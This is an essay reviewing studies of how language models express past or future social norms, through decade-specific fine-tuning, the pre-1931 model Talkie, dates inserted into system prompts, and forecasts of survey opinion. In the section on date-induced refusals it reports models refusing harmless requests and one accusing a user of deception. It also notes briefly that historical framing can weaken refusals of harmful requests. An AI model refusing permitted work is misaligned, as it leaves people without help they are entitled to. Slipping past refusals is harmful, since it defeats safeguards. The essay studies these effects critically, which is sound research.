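The results on Islam are also hard to interpret. The share of Llama's answers in which a Muslim defaced the monument was 36% in the 1980s model, 26% in the 1990s model and 38% in the 2000s model. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the rise from the 1990s model to the 2000s model reflects attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this would not explain the similar share in the 1980s model. Llama's later models also named Muslims more often as charity volunteers, so part of the rise may come from these models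 mentioning Muslims more often in any role.

More frequent mentions probably don't explain everything. When the sentence was about credit card fraud, none of the answers from Llama's 1950s model named a Muslim, compared with 72% from its 2000s model. Gemini's figure for that sentence was at most 4% in every decade, although it was trained on the same novels.

This is a problem for the paper's claim that the books, and not the underlying models, determine the biases. As evidence, Madhusudan and colleagues point out that all three models usually made nurses women and CEOs men. Those associations are so common that the models may well have shared them before fine-tuning. The fraud sentence is more informative, and its results varied a great deal with the choice of model.

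### Why novels are not opinion polls

Llama's 60% and 8% are not estimates of how many people in the 1950s thought a man should run a company. A bestseller list shows which books people bought, but it doesn't show what those people thought. A novel can portray a company run by men because the author approves, because most companies were like that, or because the author is making fun of them. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate authors' views from those of society.

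The experiment assigns each book to the decade in which it was popular, even if the book is set in another period. The 1970s collection includes Gore Vidal's *1876*, and the 2010s collection includes Stephen King's *11/22/63*, in which a man travels back to the years before the Kennedy assassination. Fine-tuning on these books teaches a model how a later author imagined an earlier period, which is the source of caricature that training on period text should avoid.

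A more basic difficulty with the CEO result is that the role did not appear in the 1950s novels. Madhusudan and colleagues also tried an older method, which measures how closely a text associates pairs of words, and it gave no result for "CEO" in those novels. They present this as an advantage of fine-tuning, since their models could still answer. But the 1950s model can't have learned its picture of a CEO from descriptions of CEOs in the novels. It must have combined what it already knew about CEOs with what the novels contain about men, women and work, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

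Fine-tuning also leaves later knowledge in place. In one answer, Gemini's 1980s model describes men in tie-dye clothes and sunglasses as having a "sassy 90s vibe".

### No decade in the prompts

The untuned models completed the same sentences, none of which names a decade. The experiment can therefore show that fine-tuning changed the answers, but not whether it worked better than a prompt would have. To find out, researchers could give the untuned Llama the CEO sentence with "It is 1955" in front of it and compare its answers with those of the 1950s model.

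They would also need to count the men and women who run companies in the novels themselves, because a stronger stereotype could be a caricature, like the exaggerated piety in imitations of Victorian fiction.

Underwood and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting in 2025 and found that fine-tuning produced more plausible answers for 1914, but they did not count stereotypes. Chi and colleagues measured attitudes to gender, but gave each film character only one year. Neither experiment shows how a current model's stereotypes change when only the decade in the prompt changes.

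### A model trained on text from before 1931

Fine-tuning can't remove what a model already knows, so some developers train new models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* lists several of these models, from Mr. Chatterbox, which has 340 million parameters and a training cutoff of 1899, to Talkie 1930, which has 13 billion parameters.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

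Software had to transcribe all of this text from paper. Modern transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the team used older systems. In a controlled test, models trained on the older software's raw text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

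The cutoff is also imperfect because some documents have the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The team built a filter to remove documents with anachronisms, but Talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. If facts from the 1940s got through, some later attitudes probably did too, and a filter for anachronistic words would be less likely to catch those.

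Instruction tuning with modern data would have taught Talkie modern manners, so Levine and colleagues created training examples from old reference works, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and etiquette manuals. This could matter for research on norms, because etiquette manuals describe how people should behave rather than how they did. One of the manuals also dates from 1859, and its advice may have been out of date by 1930.

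The team then used two modern models to improve the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Talkie's answers during further training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in artificial chats that became the last set of examples. Levine and colleagues accept that this makes Talkie's behaviour less authentic. After this process, a smaller version answered in listicles, which was easy to notice because nobody at the time wrote like that. It would be harder to notice if the model had picked up a slightly more modern view of divorce.

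Even without these influences, Talkie's answer about marriage may draw on sermons from the 1850s as well as magazines from the 1920s. Naming a year in the prompt may not fully prevent this mixing, since Underwood and colleagues found Talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

### Twelve moral questions for Talkie and GPT-5.5

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used Talkie to study how people today see the past. Talkie and GPT-5.5 completed twelve sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. One is about a married woman who takes a paid job even though her husband can support the household.

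The researchers began with about 420 questions, mostly from Gallup polls first conducted between the 1930s and 1960s. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, choosing the one in each subject category on which American opinion had changed most. They then removed questions about facts or predictions, and any that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 or today. This left 41, from which they chose eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey.

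The final twelve are about:

- married women's work, and women in high political office;
- contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, and marriage between people of different races;
- same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher;
- the death penalty, euthanasia, physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying a gun.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. This 83% rate can't be generalized to morality as a whole, because the questions were chosen from topics on which opinion has changed, which makes disagreement between an old model and a new one more likely. The list includes nothing about theft, lying or cruelty, where the two models might well agree. The researchers describe the set as a sample of contested positions, not a neutral sample of moral topics.

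The researchers' method also made the disagreement between the models clearer. They sampled 25 answers to each sentence and chose one to represent the model, favoring the side it took most often. For euthanasia and the punishment of children, the answers fell on both sides. GPT-5.5 took no side in 94 of its 300 answers, so the researchers limited it to two options. These neutral answers more likely come from its training as an assistant than from present-day public opinion, since plenty of people today will say what they think of the death penalty.

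We can't assume that Talkie's verdicts match public opinion in 1930. National polls on these subjects don't go back that far, so the researchers compared its verdicts on the eight Gallup questions with the oldest poll results they had. Talkie's verdicts agreed with public opinion on five of the eight, and guessing would get four on average. The researchers consider the abortion question a poor comparison because the 1962 poll question was about a specific case. Without it, the result is five of seven, which is still weak evidence. Some of the polls also date from decades after 1930, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed.

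### The effect on 240 participants

In the experiment, 240 adults in the United States and Britain each talked with one of the two models and tried to predict its verdicts on four of the twelve sentences. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

The Talkie group at first rated people of the past 0.80 points above people today, but afterwards rated them 0.07 points below. The GPT-5.5 group rated people of the past higher both times, by 0.61 points at first and 0.54 afterwards. The change in the Talkie group came from lower ratings of the past, not higher ratings of the present.

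Psychologists call the belief that people used to be more moral the illusion of moral decline. Talking with Talkie seems to have weakened this belief, at least for a few minutes. However, the participants knew that their model came from 1930, and many asked it about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which they could expect old-fashioned answers. Their lower ratings show that Talkie's answers influenced the participants, but not that the answers were typical of 1930.

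### The missing 1930 prompt

Both models completed the sentences without a date in the prompt, and the researchers did not ask GPT-5.5 to answer as someone from 1930. The study therefore does not show whether training works better than prompting for getting a model to express old norms. It can't rule out that a sentence about 1930 would have moved GPT-5.5 to Talkie's side on most of the ten questions, in which case training a new model would have gained little for this purpose.

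GPT-5.5 was not instructed to answer as people did in 1930. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.5 and Talkie would differ in size, style and assistant training, so it would be hard to know why their answers differed. Levine and colleagues have built a better match for Talkie, a "modern twin" that has the same design and used the same amount of computing but learned from present-day web pages. On their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers offer it specifically for controlled comparisons, and *Time Machine Experiments* suggests using it in a later study.

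The twin has had no instruction tuning, so asking it to play someone from 1930 might not work. Researchers could instead put the sentence in a newspaper article and give it to both the twin and the base version of Talkie, with and without a 1930 date at the top. Suppose the twin approves of the married woman's job in 90% of its undated answers and 60% of its dated ones, while Talkie approves in 20% either way (again, invented figures). Adding the date would then close 30 points of the 70-point gap between the two models.

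Some of the remaining 40 points could come from transcription errors in Talkie's training text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, and that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closes only about half of the gap. The researchers would also have to check which figure was closer to public opinion. For this question, they could use a 1936 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her.

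## A bare date in the system prompt: answers and refusals without role-play

Adding a bare date to the system prompt takes almost no work, unlike training a model on old text. If "Today is 1 June 1955" made a model less accepting of homosexuality, an instruction to imitate people of that time couldn't explain the change, because the prompt contains no such instruction.

### How the date gets into the prompt

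When someone types "Is it wrong to lie to a dying friend?" into a chat program, the chat template adds markers that show who is speaking, and often a few lines of system prompt, before the model receives the question. In Llama 3.2's template, one line gives the model's knowledge cutoff, December 2023, and the next gives today's date, taken from the computer's clock. The same question asked tomorrow therefore gives the model a different input.

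Zahran and colleagues found that the templates for Mistral and IBM's Granite put the date in a default system prompt, so the date disappears when a developer writes a new system prompt. Llama 3.1's template doesn't read the clock. It gives the date as 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies one.

Companies other than OpenAI also have servers that add a date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Qwen3 for the date through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Qwen3 gave the current date, 10 July 2026, even though its template contains no date, the system prompt was empty and the model had no internet access.

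### What a different date does to test scores

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried every date of 2024, the difference in a model's performance between the best and worst dates was larger on tasks that require longer answers.

| Task | Average difference, best to worst day | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three tests) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Writing short Python programs | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
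| School mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |

Longer answers give the date more chances to affect the result. If the date changes one early word, the model continues from that word and may reach a different solution. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date.

Across 366 days, the best and worst scores will be far apart even if most are similar. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's best and worst days differed by 2.1 points. The standard deviation across all days was about half a point, or 0.78% of its average score of roughly 67%.

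Rewording the system prompt had the same effect on this model (also 0.78%), and shuffling the order of the answer options had nearly the same effect (0.75%). Changing the batch size, the number of requests the computer processes together, had a somewhat smaller effect (0.61%), as did changing the numerical precision (0.52%) or the type of graphics processor (0.48%). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than these technical settings, but they tried only three to eight values of each, so I don't put much weight on the ranking.

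The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones the model was unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. A model that is nearly undecided about a moral question could therefore change its answer when the date changes, even if the date is irrelevant to the question.

Zahran and colleagues counted how many questions a model got right under one date and wrong under another. They tested six open models on four benchmarks, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly.

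For a typical combination of model and benchmark, changing the date switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the score changed by only 2.3 points because most of these switches cancelled out. On the programming test, for example, SmolLM3's results changed on 20.5% of the problems, while its score moved by 3.5 points. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the batch size (4.2%).

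An experiment on norms could miss changes of this kind if it reports only averages. Suppose a model judges 100 acts, and a new date changes ten verdicts from "wrong" to "acceptable" and nine the other way. The share of acts it calls wrong falls by only one point, although 19 of its verdicts have changed.

Zahran and colleagues also checked whether evaluation tools and published research control for the date. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards they examined sets a fixed date by default. Of the 69 papers they screened from major conferences, 16 used a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the 16 states which date its prompts contained, although 13 name the type of graphics processor and ten report the method for selecting each word.

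Neither study includes a benchmark of moral judgments, opinions or social bias. The closest is the business ethics part of MMLU, which supplied two of the 96 MMLU questions that Zahran and colleagues used for their final scores. Their safety tests measure refusals and responses to attempts to get around a model's restrictions, not moral views. These experiments show that a bare date can change scores, but they do not yet show that it can change norms. Most of their dates also fall within a three-year period, in which public attitudes would barely change.

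### Stating the year and using it

A model can state the correct year by copying it from the system prompt, so a right answer is only weak evidence that the model accepts that date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that a model can't pass by copying.

Researchers gave the model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at which verb it would write next. "Was" or "were" treats 1960 as past, while "is", "are" or "will" treats it as present or future. They repeated this with many different years and took the model's current year to be the first one for which the present and future verbs were together more likely than the past ones. In 13 models without instruction tuning and with no current date in the prompt, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

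The researchers then gave models a system prompt that began "The current year is", trying every year from 1900 to 2250. Their main test used versions of OLMo2-1B, a small open model. One version was instruction-tuned with a year in the system prompt. When asked directly, it named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7%. A version without this training scored 50.7% and 1.4%. In every case, the year implied by the verb tense stayed between 2019 and 2030.

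The table shows some of the results for the version with the special tuning.

| Year in the system prompt | Year the model named | Year implied by its verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

When the prompt said it was 1988, the model still preferred "In 2005 there was", as if 2005 were past. When the prompt said it was 2058, the model treated 2040 as still to come.

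The two abilities come from different stages of training. When asked for the current year ten times, OLMo2-1B gave widely varying answers before instruction tuning and answered 2023 every time afterwards. When the researchers moved the years in the tuning examples forward by 200, it answered 2223. The link between years and verb tenses is harder to change because it forms in the first stage of training, from an enormous number of phrases like "In 1960 there was".

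Tuning on shifted years moved the verb tense for some targets in the next few decades, but not for 1988 or 2223. The researchers also edited the model's weights directly. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the tense within six years of the target for all eight years they tried, but the edited models still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked what year it was.

Moral attitudes may behave more like verb tense than like the stated year, because a model learns much about them from ordinary text in pretraining. If so, a model could correctly answer "1955" when asked the year and still express a present-day view of homosexuality. This is speculation, since van Adrichem and colleagues did not test attitudes. The comparison with verb tense is also less exact because instruction tuning strongly affects moral answers.

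Results varied among the other models. Qwen3.5-9B named the stated year every time, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also named the year every time, and its verb tense matched in 53.3% of cases. Gemma3-4B's verb tense matched more often than its direct answer (39.9% against 23.1%). These figures count only exact matches, so a verb tense that moved most of the way to the target year still counts as a failure.

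Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the largest current models. In *ViAdminShift*, for example, the stated date largely determined which map Claude Opus 5.5 used.

### When a model refuses because of the date

Refusals are ambiguous evidence of old norms. A model applying the standards of 1955 might decline to discuss contraception, but a model can also refuse because it treats the date as an error or because it lacks information about recent events.

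Some models have rejected true dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two public examples from 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that a model rejected the claim that it was 2025 and repeatedly accused him of trying to trick it. The software developer Simon Willison asked Google's Nano Banana about events in December 2024, and it replied that this date was in the future, although its stated knowledge cutoff was June 2025. A model's training data ends before its release, so the actual date can look like a future date.

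A model can also refuse a question because it is uncertain which answer is current. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo2 models 54 questions, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, without giving a date. Before instruction tuning, the models never refused, but 81% of their answers were out of date. After tuning, they refused 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The refusal rate here measures how a model handles uncertainty about the present, not its moral or social norms.

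Zahran and colleagues got models to refuse ordinary questions by changing only the date. They searched about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year for the ones that changed a model's output the most. Some of these dates lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by up to 36.5 points, mostly because the models refused to answer.

The researchers read 41 wrong answers that Llama 3.2 3B gave under dates in 1963, all to tasks it had got right under the usual date. Twenty-five were refusals, of which only six mentioned the date or the knowledge cutoff. Most of the others contained only a statement that the model couldn't help. One answer that wasn't a refusal included an objection that 1 July 1963 was before the birth of the computer, but the model then did the task. The answer failed because the instructions prohibited commas and the objection contained some.

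The line about the knowledge cutoff explains part of the loss of accuracy. When the date is set in 1941, the prompt gives Llama a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date more than eighty years earlier. The researchers changed or removed that line and measured the loss again.

| Knowledge cutoff in the prompt | Loss on MMLU, 25 February 1941 | Loss on instruction-following, 28 September 1963 |
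|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |
| Line removed | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. But a cutoff of 3000 also reduces the loss without removing the contradiction, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation. Small differences are unreliable because each figure comes from 96 questions.

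The same two dates were among those that increased refusals in the test with 100 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Usual date | Dates in 2024–2026 | 28 September 1963 | 25 February 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 6–9% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 9–10% | 31% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 12% | 10–12% | 22% | 24% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 18% | 17–20% | 19% | 17% |
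| gpt-oss-20B | 10% | 8–12% | 12% | 10% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2% | 0–3% | 0% | 2% |

Zahran and colleagues included these two dates because the search had found that they damaged Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy, so the dates are not typical of the past. At four random dates outside 2024–2026, the same model refused only 9–12% of the harmless requests, and none of these increases was statistically significant. An experiment that used 25 February 1941 would greatly overstate the effect of a distant date.

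Old-fashioned norms are an unlikely explanation for the Llama models' additional refusals, because dates in 1963 also made Llama 3.2 3B refuse questions in a test mainly about algebra, anatomy and astronomy. Mistral's result is harder to explain, because its refusals of harmless requests doubled under the 1941 date, but old dates did not make it refuse ordinary test questions. A breakdown by topic would help, because period norms would be a more plausible explanation if the additional refusals were mostly about sex or drugs, for example, than if they were spread evenly across topics.

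Refusal rates for harmful requests were more stable. The six models refused between 62% and 99% of these requests under the usual date, and no other date made a statistically significant difference according to the main classifier. According to a simpler classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases, Mistral's rate fell from 83% to 73% under both the 1941 and the 1963 date. Framing the request itself historically can weaken some models' refusals, but that is a different change from putting a new date in the system prompt.

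Zahran and colleagues also tested detectors designed to recognise harmful prompts from Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity. The detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts with the date used in their training, and 10–12% with 28 September 1963. The 1963 date may make the model represent ordinary requests as more dangerous, or the detectors may be unreliable with a date so unlike the one in their training examples.

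### Telling the year from any other change to the prompt

Trying many dates within a year is one way to check whether the year matters. Llama 3.2 3B lost 19.8 points on MMLU under the date 1 July 1963, but only 5.2 under 14 July 1963. The difference was even larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 36.5 points under 17 January 3846 and gained one point under 14 July of the same year.

Within 2024–2026, the month explained 41–63% of the variation in how far a date shifted the output of both Llama models, compared with 3–11% for the year. For Mistral, the year explained 83–95%. A researcher who compares January 1955 with July 2025 might therefore be measuring the effect of the month.

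An example with invented figures shows how much the number of dates matters. A model rates homosexuality on the ten-point scale with each of 20 dates from 1955 and 20 from 2025 in its prompt. Its ratings average 5.1 for 1955 and 5.9 for 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each year.

- With one date from each year, the difference has a standard error of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57. The 95% range around the true difference of 0.8 is then −0.3 to 1.9, so a single comparison could easily show no effect or even the opposite one.
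- With 20 dates from each year, the standard error is 0.4 × √(2/20) = 0.13, and the range narrows to about 0.55 to 1.05.

Even a reliable difference between two years could come from the tokens in the dates rather than their meaning. Researchers can test how much any added text matters by replacing "Today is 1 June 1955" with an irrelevant line of the same token length, such as one about the weather. They would need several such lines, since one might have an unusual effect. If these lines change the moral answers as much as the date does, there is no reason to attribute the change to the year.

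Neither study of hidden dates included this control. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system prompt and different user locations, and found effects about as large as the date's, but they did not match the length of the text. Zahran and colleagues changed only the date and the cutoff line, so they do not claim that dates have a special effect.

The irrelevant text used as a control should not contain a number that looks like a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found an internal signal in OLMo2-7B that affects whether the model treats a year as past or future. In the early layers, the signal also appeared for numbers such as 1789 in an arithmetic problem. "The meeting is in room 1955" might therefore have some of the same effect as a date. It would then be a poor neutral control, but a useful extra test of whether the model responds to the number or to the claim about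 today's date.

Another method keeps the same dates in the prompt and changes only what they refer to. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. Each version also had a collection date, which records when someone downloaded it and shouldn't affect the answer.

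The researchers asked which team Harris played for on 16 July 2025. They gave one version of the page that day as its collection date and the other the day after, then swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, five open models answered correctly 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version had the date in the question. Both prompts contained the same texts and dates, so the models must have responded to which date belonged to which version. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on a smaller set of pages.

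A similar swap could test the norms a model expresses. One prompt might say "Today's date: 1 June 1955. File date: 1 June 2025." and the other would have the two dates reversed. Both prompts would contain "1955", so its presence alone could not explain a difference in the model's view of homosexuality. The file date might still interfere, because Oh and colleagues found that dates labelled as irrelevant could still change models' answers.

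The experiment should also include questions that norms can't affect, such as long division. If a model refused to answer them when given a 1963 date, that would suggest a problem with the date itself.

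## Future years: norms with no record to check against

A researcher who puts 1955 in a prompt can look up what people wrote that year. No writing from 2050 or 2100 exists yet, so researchers have no record to check and models have no training data from those years.

There are very few experiments on future norms. The closest are a set of forecasts of American survey answers and a benchmark that treats later centuries as the future of earlier ones. No published experiment seems to have put a future date in the system prompt and measured the model's own moral judgments. Zahran and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues used far-future dates, but they studied accuracy, refusals and verb tense.

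### Where an answer about 2100 could come from

Suppose we ask a model how adults in some country will rate homosexuality on the ten-point scale in 2050 and 2100. The national average was 4 in 2000 and 6 in 2020 (both figures are invented).

The model could extend the trend. The average rose by 0.1 points a year, so a straight line reaches 9 in 2050 and 14 in 2100, which is above the top of the scale. The trend has to level off somewhere, and the past figures don't show where. Models seem likely to answer familiar survey questions this way, because they appear to have learned that values generally become more secular and permissive.

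The model could also borrow from the many stories and forecasts about 2100 in its training text. Stories need conflict, so it might describe a state that licenses parents or a society that is horrified by meat. These answers would probably be extreme and vary a lot from one request to the next. They would resemble the caricatures of Victorians, except that there are no real people of 2100 to compare them with.

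The model could instead repeat present norms and answer 6 for both years. Assistant training makes this more likely. *Token and Taboo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers train models to be "harmless" relative to current norms. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) questions how well models can represent changes in values, because their training text comes from specific contemporary cultures.

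Asking a model about 2030, 2040 and so on could help show where its answers about future norms come from. The answers should change gradually if the model is extending a trend and stay the same if it is repeating present norms, and they might jump suddenly if it is drawing on fiction. But we couldn't tell from any of these patterns whether the answers are right.

Some future norms will also concern questions that no survey has asked yet. Gallup first asked in 2021 whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable (*U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, 2026), so a forecaster in 2001 would have had no trend on that question to extend.

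### A test that a survey can score

Researchers can test a model's forecasts of the near future against surveys conducted after its training data ends. For example, if the training data ends in 2023, it can't contain the results of a 2026 survey.

Social scientists have made similar predictions without language models. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, argued that a few variables make cultural change roughly predictable, although unique events and national circumstances limit the precision. They predicted where every country likely to take part in the next wave of the World Values Survey would fall on their cultural map.

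A researcher could ask a language model, "What percentage of American adults will say in 2026 that divorce is morally acceptable?" The model's forecast has to be more accurate than two simple forecasts. One repeats the last survey result from before the training data ends, and the other extends the line through the last two results.

Here is an example with invented percentages. The surveys are four years apart, so the straight-line forecast is the 2022 figure plus the change since 2018.

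| Share who accept | 2018 | 2022 | Straight line for 2026 | Model's forecast for 2026 | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 60 | 66 | 72 | 70 | 67 |
| Sex before marriage | 64 | 68 | 72 | 72 | 65 |
| The death penalty | 58 | 54 | 50 | 51 | 55 |
| Euthanasia | 50 | 53 | 56 | 58 | 60 |

The model's errors are 3, 7, 4 and 2 points, for an average of 4. The average error is 5.25 points for the straight line and 3 points for assuming no change from the 2022 results. A study that compared the model only with the straight line would report a success, even though assuming no change was more accurate.

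Four questions are too few for a reliable test. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could determine the ranking. Researchers would also need to switch off web search and, as with past years, ask the same questions without naming a year.

This test suits prompts that ask the model to predict other people's answers. If the prompt only states a date, such as "Today is 15 May 2026", a verdict that differs from the survey wouldn't be an error, and the model may not treat that date as current.

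*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a non-moral subject. Seven models estimated the results of yearly surveys of staff who monitor computer networks for attacks, from 2017 to 2025 (there was no survey in 2020). The later surveys took place after GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended. Every model's estimates matched the real percentages poorly, and the match changed little from year to year. The researchers interpret this as a failure to track change, but a model that followed every change and was always wrong by the same amount could produce the same pattern. Comparing the models' forecasts with the previous year's survey would have been more informative.

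### A forecast for 2024

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) comes closest to the test above. The system prompt tells GPT-4o that it is a social scientist in 2021. The model then predicts the share of Americans who will say in the 2024 General Social Survey that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all", given the shares from earlier years: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and the interviews began in April 2024, so the training data can't include the result.

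GPT-4o predicted 69%, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the survey result was 54.7%. Ghenis says the model extrapolated the trend, but simple extrapolations of the figures in the prompt give lower numbers.

| Forecast | Predicted share for 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 points |
| Line through the last two figures | 67% | 12.3 points |
| No change from 2021 | 62% | 7.3 points |
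| Best-fitting line through all six figures | 61% | 5.9 points |

This result comes from one question and one older model, so it doesn't show that models always overshoot. GPT-4o also overestimated support for legal marijuana, by 4.5 points.

In Ghenis's other main test, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received survey results up to 2010 on 16 questions and predicted the results for 2024. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. Ghenis counts 15 predictions in the right direction, although the results table shows only 14. The model usually made the opposite error from before, predicting too little change. Support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%. Acceptance of sex before marriage rose from 53% to 65%, and the model predicted 56%.

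The model had to predict less far ahead than the test's fourteen-year span suggests. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it probably included a lot about the decade after 2010, possibly including survey results. The list of 16 also leaves out same-sex relations, the question that GPT-4o got badly wrong.

### Was it a real reversal?

The drop in acceptance of same-sex relations could partly come from a change in how the survey collects answers. It relied on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, used a mix of methods in 2021, and has since collected most answers online. NORC, which runs the survey, warns in *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3a* that changes seen in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect these new methods instead of new opinions.

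That probably isn't the whole explanation. Acceptance, calculated from the counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, was 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022, so most of the drop came after the survey had moved online. Gallup, which asks a different question, also found a decline. The share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 and 62% in May 2026. Among Republicans, it fell by 21 points after 2022.

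A straight line through Gallup's 2001 and 2022 figures reaches 77% in 2026, an error of 15 points. Assuming no change after 2022 gives an error of 9 points. Both forecasts are poor, but a model that had learned only that societies become more permissive would probably have done worse than the no-change forecast.

Ghenis argues that the drop may be short-term noise and that the rise over 48 years matters more for long-range forecasts. The long rise is real, but if we can dismiss any miss over a few years as noise, no survey in the near future can show that a forecast for 2100 is wrong.

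### What GPT-4o said about 2050 and 2100

Ghenis also had GPT-4o forecast answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table shows six of the seven questions.

| Answer | 2024 survey | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 55% | 66% | 75% | 80% |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 65% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 68% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
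| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 40% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
| Most people can be trusted | 25% | 28% | 27% | 27% |

Most of these forecasts either continue a liberal trend until it levels off or barely change. None resembles science fiction, perhaps because the request was for survey percentages rather than a description of life in 2100. Three forecasts stop at exactly 80%, which looks more like a convenient round number than an estimate from data.

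The uncertainty ranges are even less convincing. Ghenis widened them by 21% because the model had been overconfident about 2024, and the 80% range for marijuana in 2050 now reaches 103%. For five of the seven questions, the range for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050, although a forecast fifty years further out should be less certain. Ghenis describes the numbers as predictions to check later, not as reliable projections.

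### Later centuries as the future of earlier ones

Researchers can test forecasts over longer periods without waiting by starting in the past. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models to represent the people of those centuries. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas.

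In the PG-Predict test, another model learns from the stand-ins' preferences one century at a time. It scores higher when its values are closer to the stand-ins' values, and later centuries count for more. Some versions learn the current century's preferences, while others calculate what the next preferences would be if past changes continued, and learn those.

Whether extrapolation helped depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best version with extrapolation scored 29.5 and the best version without it scored 23.3. With direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on preferences, the version without extrapolation scored 31.7, the highest score overall and slightly above the 31.3 with extrapolation.

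Qiu and colleagues note that "first-order" extrapolation never ranked first, and take this as a hint that moral progress is complicated. The result is hard to interpret because their paper describes the method as a first-order polynomial, which would be a straight line, but gives a formula that makes the next century's preferences the same as the last one's.

The paper calls its results exploratory and reports that the stand-in models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, so predicting these models is not the same as predicting history. The stand-ins also started from a modern Llama model, so even the thirteenth-century one had learned from modern text. No prompt in the experiment names a future year, so the results don't show how a model would answer a question about 2100.

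### Predicting a norm and endorsing it

A forecast that 80% of Americans will accept same-sex relations in 2100 says nothing about whether they should. Three similar prompts show how easily the two questions become confused:

- "What share of Americans in 2100 will say that raising animals for food is wrong?" asks for a prediction.
- "Today is 1 June 2100. Is raising animals for food wrong?" could produce a prediction, a performance or the model's usual view.
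- "Is raising animals for food wrong, whatever people think in 2100?" asks for a moral judgment, which no survey can score.

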